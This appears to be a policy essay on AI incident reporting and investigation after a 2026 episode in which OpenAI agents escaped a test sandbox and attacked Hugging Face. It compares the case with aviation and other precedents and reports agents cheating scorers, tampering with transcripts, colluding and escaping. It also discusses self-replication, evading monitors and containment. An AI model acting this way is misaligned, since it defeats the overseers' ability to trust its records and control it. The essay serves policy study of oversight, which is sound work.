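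The first three categories all require harm, so a developer does not have to report the theft of its most powerful model, or a model it cannot shut down, unless the incident has already harmed people or falls under the fourth category.

The attack fell into the fourth category only if it met three conditions, the first of which is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August findings strengthened the case that they had. Agents had looked for ways to get past a scorer they expected to read their transcripts, and some had falsified entries in their own records. OpenAI could still argue that trying to fool a test's scorer is different from subverting the company's monitoring.

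Under the second condition, the law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so this condition probably didn't rule out a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

A material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Autonomous hacking makes worse events possible, but so do most improvements in AI. However, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. The law does not define how large an increase in risk is "material", so a company could argue either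 that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

### What a report would have told California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later explained that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders have few ways to check, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The office's first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is due in January 2027.

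Even a mandatory report would have contained little information. On the state's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so it would have had until 4 August to submit the form. On 21 July, it published more information than the form requires.

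The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but requires reports to contain almost the same information. From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Developers must give the auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but the auditors' job is to check whether the company has followed its published safety framework and the law's other transparency rules, not to find out why an AI agent attacked someone.

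An earlier version of New York's bill had a broader definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or escaping, if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. That wording would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed it but have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

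State attorneys general have responded to the incident, which the reporting law did not cover. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation and that fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data on the incident. They can investigate whether laws were broken, but a company facing a possible lawsuit has a strong reason to disclose as little as it can.

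### What the EU rules leave out

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that cause death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. The Act sets no minimum, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

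OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The Act may not have required this, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the model behind most of the agents was unreleased.

GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents and fine developers, so it can investigate incidents itself. But it also enforces the rules, and a serious incident might show that its own supervision had failed. The US Department of Commerce was in the same position when it investigated air crashes before 1938.

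### GovAI's seven recommendations

Most of GovAI's recommendations have a counterpart in aviation:

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest aviation practice |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Operators must report certain dangerous events even if nobody was hurt |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The NTSB investigates crashes on test flights |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The NTSB |
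| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Registration marks and transponders |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Flight recorders, and the duty to preserve wreckage |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report to NASA |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The NTSB publicly rates replies to its recommendations |

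The first two would have made the most difference in 2026. OpenAI staff noticed the first signs of trouble in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a near-miss rule had covered internal testing, a government could have heard about those signs while there was still time to ask questions. Deciding what such a rule should leave out is difficult, since METR found dozens of milder cases at four companies within a couple of months. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and rapid notice only for the most severe.

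GovAI's last recommendation, that someone make sure developers fix the failure, goes further than the NTSB can. When the FAA rejects an NTSB recommendation, the NTSB can only publish its disapproval. Enforcing fixes takes a regulator's powers, so it would be safer to give that job to a body separate from the investigator, for the same reason that Congress separated the two roles in aviation.

### Candid reports and legal liability

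A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for what they report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. For example, fear of fines discourages voluntary reports. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each goal. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

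AI developers face the same problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help other developers avoid the same failure, but also help anyone suing the company.

Aviation's practice of protecting people who report mistakes may not transfer easily to AI, though. The NASA system mostly protects individual pilots and controllers, who risk losing their licences over an honest mistake. A safe harbour for AI developers would protect some of the world's most valuable companies, which may have taken the risk on purpose to save time or money. One compromise would be to protect the engineers who report and leave their employer liable.

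People other than developers also know about incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. California's form is open to the public, which helps, but some victims never notice an incident, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed theirs.

### A federal investigator with subpoena power

In September, after METR published its findings, Arnold and Llerena wrote in *The Guardian* that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what OpenAI had done. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The new body could compel documents and testimony, have the staff and resources to examine AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on companies, it would open an investigation only when clear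 triggers were met, limit the investigation to the incident, and protect certain confidential information. One agency would have priority so a company would not face several inquiries at once.

With a subpoena, investigators could have demanded training records and internal messages about why the tests continued after the June alert, both of which METR's terms excluded. They could also have set their own dates and questions. Even with that power, an agency would need a secure place to run the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted, and people who knew what to look for. Retraining a model to test a suspected cause would also cost far more than examining a broken piston rod.

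The proposal is less clear about liability. Protecting confidential information would keep trade secrets from competitors, but it would not keep the investigators' conclusions out of damages suits. US aviation law does bar the NTSB's conclusions from such suits.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried something like this for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work inside the Department of Homeland Security in February 2022. Its members were federal officials and private security experts. Biden told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software update, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. It then studied Lapsus$, a hacking group that included teenagers.

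Its third review, published in April 2024, was the most impressive. In 2023, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft publicly gave a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, but the board found that the company did not know. Microsoft left its mistaken account uncorrected for months, until the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

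The board did this without subpoena power, so it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Microsoft cooperated, but it had large government contracts to protect, and a company with less to lose could have refused. The Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act. The board also had an independence problem because some members worked for competitors of the companies it reviewed. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review.

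In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's private members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board's members had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could dismiss them by memo.

A bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 18 November 2026). The old board's history shows that members need some protection from dismissal and that investigators need the power to subpoena companies that will not cooperate. Companies will also want to know whether prosecutors and plaintiffs can use what they hand over. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to protect members from dismissal, but a statute could at least make the board itself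 harder to abolish.

### The White House's own process

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

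The next day three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for such incidents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As Hoefer describes it, the guidance speaks of a "control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's limits, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

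This definition fits the incidents of 2026 much better than California's does. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets it, and the visa applications appear to, although they fell far below SB 53's threshold. But the guidance is voluntary, and Congress has passed no law to back the task force's demand for disclosure. The process also has no independent investigator. The Pentagon is a customer for advanced AI, so it has an interest in how these incidents look, and developers would still analyse the root causes of their own incidents.

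Voluntary reporting can also be slow. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A duty to disclose "immediately" does little to prevent such delays if it applies only once the developer discovers what its model has done.

### The case against a federal AI agency

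A bill for an AI safety board stalled in the Senate in September 2026. That month Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that any such agency would be a mistake. He reasons that since *Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so any president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will, whatever companies that president favoured.

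Events since then support the worry. In November, sources told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Gadinis would rely on private standards and auditors, as in accounting. An international accounting board began in 1973 under the profession's control. In 2001 it became independent of the firms that paid for it, with full-time members on salaries from a foundation. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, and lack only a common standard and outside auditors to check that they meet it.

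Accounting is a less reassuring example than Gadinis suggests. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Auditors can also tell whether a company did what a standard requires, but they don't work out what the standard should have required. Somebody has to do that when agents behave in ways that a company's procedures had not anticipated, as they did at OpenAI.

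Political control of an investigator would also do less damage than control of a regulator. A president who controlled a licensing agency could block a rival's model or approve a friend's, while one who controlled an investigator could distort or suppress findings. That would still be harmful, but the NTSB has kept criticising the FAA since losing most of its legal protection. Private auditing and a public investigator could coexist, as INPO and a federal regulator do for nuclear plants.

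### Bills before Congress in December

Several other bills would require incident reports without creating a body to investigate them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members unveiled in July, includes a reporting requirement as well as shutdown powers, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). One of its sponsors, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has also introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

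A third bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill includes incident reporting and an emergency authority, and would override state law in three areas. Where a federal law replaces state reporting rules, only incidents that meet the federal definition will have to be reported, so a narrow definition could leave the public knowing less than it does now.

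Support for some kind of law is growing in both parties. A House caucus on AI safety launched on 19 November with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus's press release cited the Hugging Face breach. But the parties disagree about what is missing. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

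Democrats won both chambers in November, but the outgoing Congress sits until early January, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

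## Whether a rogue AI outbreak would allow targeted reform

Suppose Congress had already created an AI investigator with subpoena power when agents began copying themselves across computers nobody had given them. The investigator could do little unless a targeted reform was possible after such an event. The hopeful argument that it would be possible has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments can make a targeted reform after a crisis if investigators can trace the mechanism, a control point exists, a substitute is affordable, results are measurable and a capable body can act.
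2. A rogue AI outbreak could meet all five conditions.
3. So governments could respond to a rogue AI outbreak with a targeted reform.

The first premise rests on a handful of cases, and NASA still lost a second shuttle after meeting most of the conditions. But most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The argument also assumes that governments would still be able to carry out reforms after the outbreak.

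### Tracing what happened and why

People investigating AI incidents may have two advantages over crash investigators. An agent's transcript lists the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and investigators can search other transcripts for similar incidents. When Anthropic did this, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One outside partner had built the exercises in all four of the company's serious incidents, which gives investigators a lead, as several crashes of one aircraft model would.

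Developers can also rerun a model from the moment before it went wrong, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that developers can diagnose a model the way engineers diagnose a machine. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA concluded that it had probably started at a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Engineers could change each of those things. Developers grow a model through training rather than assembling it from parts they understand, so they have no comparable faulty part to look for.

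This is a serious objection to any claim that investigators know why the July agents wanted to cheat. It is a weaker objection to reform, because the Navy fixed its submarines without establishing what sank Thresher. Reformers may be able to act knowing only that training had rewarded cheating and that agents could reach the internet.

The records may be unreliable. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some made a transcript show one command while they ran another. Others tried to force resets that would have wiped their recent history. Agents had regained administrator access a day before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so the agents could have deleted messages first. METR thinks this unlikely but cannot rule it out. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it saw affected the logs its graders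 and monitors use.

In an outbreak, the agents might be running on computers where nobody else was keeping a log at all.

### Finding a control point

A handful of companies train the most capable models. The models run on specialised chips, mostly made by one Taiwanese company, and mainly in data centres whose owners can cut off a customer. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a containment plan on this dependence. Responders would cut a runaway system off from the data centres, networks and electricity it needs, so they would not have to outwit it. Gruetzemacher also describes a short window after an escape when a capable system still depends on machines that people can identify.

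After that window, the comparison with ozone no longer holds. Closing the CFC factories was enough because the gas already in the air slowly broke down, but stolen model weights don't decay and can be copied any number of times. Johnson & Johnson could recall Tylenol because the bottles stayed where people put them, which a rogue AI may not do.

Agents may also adapt to what responders do. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, where automatic cut-offs like a stock exchange's trading halts may be enough, from an adversary that works against the response. An adversary might leave dormant copies on household devices, with a program to monitor the news for signs that the restrictions were ending. Nobody has seen an agent do this. But in July agents found a new way to reach the internet within two days of OpenAI's repairs. When one of them discovered how to make Hugging Face's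 servers leak data and another posted a working version of the method, hundreds stopped their other work to use it. The Tylenol copycats, by contrast, had to learn the method from the news and act alone.

### Separating the hazard from the product

Consumers could still buy painkillers and refrigerators after manufacturers sealed the bottles and replaced CFCs. It is less clear that AI developers could remove the hazard and keep what they sell. OpenAI considers models that work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks, but its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. It also points out that users often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating in training.

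The stability of CFCs also made them both useful and harmful, and chemists partly solved this with substitutes that broke down sooner. The AI equivalent would be a model that persists with a hard task but stops at a boundary it isn't allowed to cross. Some evidence suggests that developers can move in that direction. Newer Anthropic models did less harm than Mythos 5 in the exercise with no permitted solution, and OpenAI's usual customer instructions and software prevented most attacks in early experiments. Still, the newer Anthropic models did serious harm far more often than any airline would accept from an autopilot.

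Developers can withstand at least a short interruption to training. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company stopped some of its training after the July attack. A longer pause would put a developer at a much greater disadvantage if competitors kept going, so developers might prefer a common rule to a voluntary one, as drug makers did in 1982.

### Measuring results and acting across borders

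A developer can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, though the model may recognise that it is being tested. Counts of real incidents are less reliable. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Some incidents come to light only because outsiders go looking. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents posting there identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and believe that OpenAI knew about the posts and said nothing. Scientists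 caught unreported CFC-11 production because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, where a few monitoring stations can detect it. Rogue agents leave no comparable trace, so a government could not easily tell whether its reform had worked.

Congress has not yet created an AI investigator. An outbreak also might not stay in one country. Gruetzemacher expects governments would have to either coordinate or act on other countries' territory without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control argues that every country has a stake in preventing it, because an AI system outside human control threatens people whichever country built it.

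That is a common interest, much like the one in the ozone layer. But the ozone treaty gave governments years to check one another's figures, and customs officers could stop a shipment of CFCs. In an outbreak, a government might have hours to decide whether to shut down its own data centres because a rival said it should, and it could reasonably suspect a trick.

### Agents on rented servers

The conditions are easier to judge in a particular case, such as one in which agents escape from a test at a known American company, copy their model's weights and run them on cloud servers using stolen account details. Something partly similar happened in July, when agents took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack, though they did not copy their own weights there.

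A frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware, so the copies would probably show up as unusual activity on somebody's cloud account. The developer could tell cloud companies what to look for, and those companies could suspend the accounts. Investigators could then examine the original model and its training records, if the law gave them access. They could also compare the agents' transcripts with the cloud companies' logs, which would have been harder for the agents to alter.

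This outbreak resembles an air accident because investigators know who made the product, several organisations hold records, and competitors' products probably share the weakness. The immediate response would be closer to the Tylenol recall. A later reform could require developers to keep model weights where agents under test cannot reach them, and require cloud companies to verify anyone who rents that much computing power. Both rules target conditions the outbreak needed and would cover other developers' agents without affecting most AI users.

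Such repairs would not change whatever led the agents to escape, so the agents might look for ways around them. Aviation has no close parallel to this problem.

The first such outbreak could well be clumsy. According to Wiblin (2026), David Rein tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company and found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs and monitors that were trivial to trick. But the models were too bad at other necessary steps to do meaningful damage yet. A clumsy escape from a known developer is the most favourable case for the hopeful argument, if somebody stops it early.

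### A modified model with no known operator

A rogue AI outbreak could begin with someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, modifies it to spread by itself and disappears. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report on experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices. They think small models may be only months away from copying themselves across smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. In their tests, a fairly small model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

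*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes some of the limits. The Anthropic team linked 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the team had left a port open without a password, so real devices would probably be harder to infect. When Saxton then ran a much smaller model on a home computer and let it control three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

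If better models make such an outbreak possible, investigators could take a copy from an infected box and run it as often as they liked. METR could not do this with the main model in the July attack. Investigators might never learn who released the model, but the Tylenol case suggests they could find a fix without knowing. The equivalent of Tylenol's tamper-evident seal would be a rule requiring manufacturers to secure these ports before they sell a device. The rule would also protect buyers from ordinary malware, so its cost would be easy to justify.

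But devices already in people's homes would stay vulnerable for years, much as old foam and refrigerators kept leaking CFCs. Buyers of cheap boxes with no recognisable brand would also be hard to reach with a recall.

Zhou and Freeman expect that copies of such a model might double in number every few days, with no central point where anyone could shut them off. Suppose they double every five days, and that device owners and internet providers then remove a share *r* of them. The number of copies changes every five days by a factor of

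2(1 − *r*)

so it falls only if they remove more than half. If they remove 40%, 1,000 copies become about 3,000 in a month. If they remove 60%, the number falls to about 260 in a month, and clearing the last copy takes around five months. Even that is optimistic, because people will find the easiest copies first and the remaining ones may adapt.

Governments could intervene earlier by requiring safety tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, as the 1938 drug law did before a medicine's first sale. The rule would not affect models that people had already downloaded, and it would bind only developers in countries that adopted it. A ban on publishing capable models would cover more variants but would burden many researchers and businesses uninvolved in the outbreak.

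This outbreak partly resembles the Tylenol tampering, because the culprit is unknown, and ozone depletion, because the source of harm is spread around the world and lasts a long time. Neither case involved a cause that multiplies, may resist removal and has no owner who could be ordered to stop it. Governments could make another outbreak less likely, but they might be unable to end this one.

### What the July attack was a warning of

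Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks people have overdramatised the July attack. He says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." On this view the remedies are fairly ordinary. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, suggests in the same article that OpenAI should have physically separated its tests from outside networks.

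Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that "rogue" is wrong if it means the model had developed malicious goals. He still thinks the word fits, because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

The article appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which then looked like one agent's attempt to steal answers. METR's later findings count against Woodward's claim that the agent did what it was asked. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But METR also found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so "cheating" is still a fair description of their aim.

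Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the attack a major warning, and perhaps the last one. These agents made little effort to deceive people, but she thinks they could easily have done so if they had tried. In late August she expected that by late February 2027 frontier agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside their own developer. From there they might disable the monitoring and recruit newer models. Companies might also cover up the problem, so the next serious incident could be harder to see. Her forecast rests on her judgement of how fast agents are improving, which METR's investigation did not measure.

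Cotra also disagrees with Woodward about the remedy. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls only securing test environments a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. She wants uniformly enforced minimum standards that remove the motive to cheat. If she is right, the isolation rules that look promising after an escape to rented servers would help for a while and then fail the third test, because the harm would happen by another route. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also said the attack could be a "big moment" for the world.

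Other people expect a long series of smaller failures that developers learn from, as airlines learned from air accidents. They reason that agents vary, so reckless or incompetent ones will probably act before patient and capable ones. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation quite well. Several developers and a government institute had agents misbehave on real systems, nobody is known to have died, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their monitoring.

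Repetition can also make people complacent. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that slightly more determined escape attempts will stop being news, much as NASA's managers got used to foam falling off the shuttle. Retraining a model after each incident might stop it from cheating or teach it to cheat without anyone noticing, and the incident count would fall in both cases. Fixing a confusing approach chart, by contrast, does not make the remaining hazards harder to find.

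### If the first severe outbreak cannot be reversed

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Learning from accidents works only for the first kind, because it requires institutions that survive the accident, as airlines, regulators and investigators did after the Tenerife collision.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI conspicuously went rogue and the players took a few months to shut it down worldwide. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players concluded that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. The exercise is weak evidence that a real outbreak would end the same way, because it mainly reflects what its players and designers believe about AI. But it does show how a response that looks complete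 could come too late.

Even a small chance of an irreversible outbreak matters if it takes several accidents to learn how to prevent them. Wind shear brought down three US airliners before the FAA required better training and warning systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each severe AI outbreak had a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance that three outbreaks would all be reversible would be 0.95³, or about 86%, and for ten it would be about 60%.

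Someone who thinks the true figure is close to zero can reasonably rely on learning from accidents. Woodward's description of the July attack gives that view some support, but a later model may be much more capable. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a weaker AI than the one they should fear most, so survivors may draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they should build better defensive AI even faster.

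The ozone treaty is the most useful precedent here because governments acted on a forecast. That forecast rested on well-tested chemistry, and nobody can forecast an AI agent's behaviour nearly as well. Early action on AI would therefore have to rely more on near misses and experiments with existing models.

Gruetzemacher suggests preparing so that people could recover from some outbreaks that would otherwise be irreversible. People could install physical controls for shutting down power supplies quickly, and require cryptographic authorisation before autonomous machines can act. Reserves of food and medicine would make it less dangerous for a government to cut off networks in an emergency. Much of this would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster, so governments could pay for it without first settling the argument between Woodward and Cotra. However, a capable AI might persuade people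 not to use the physical controls.
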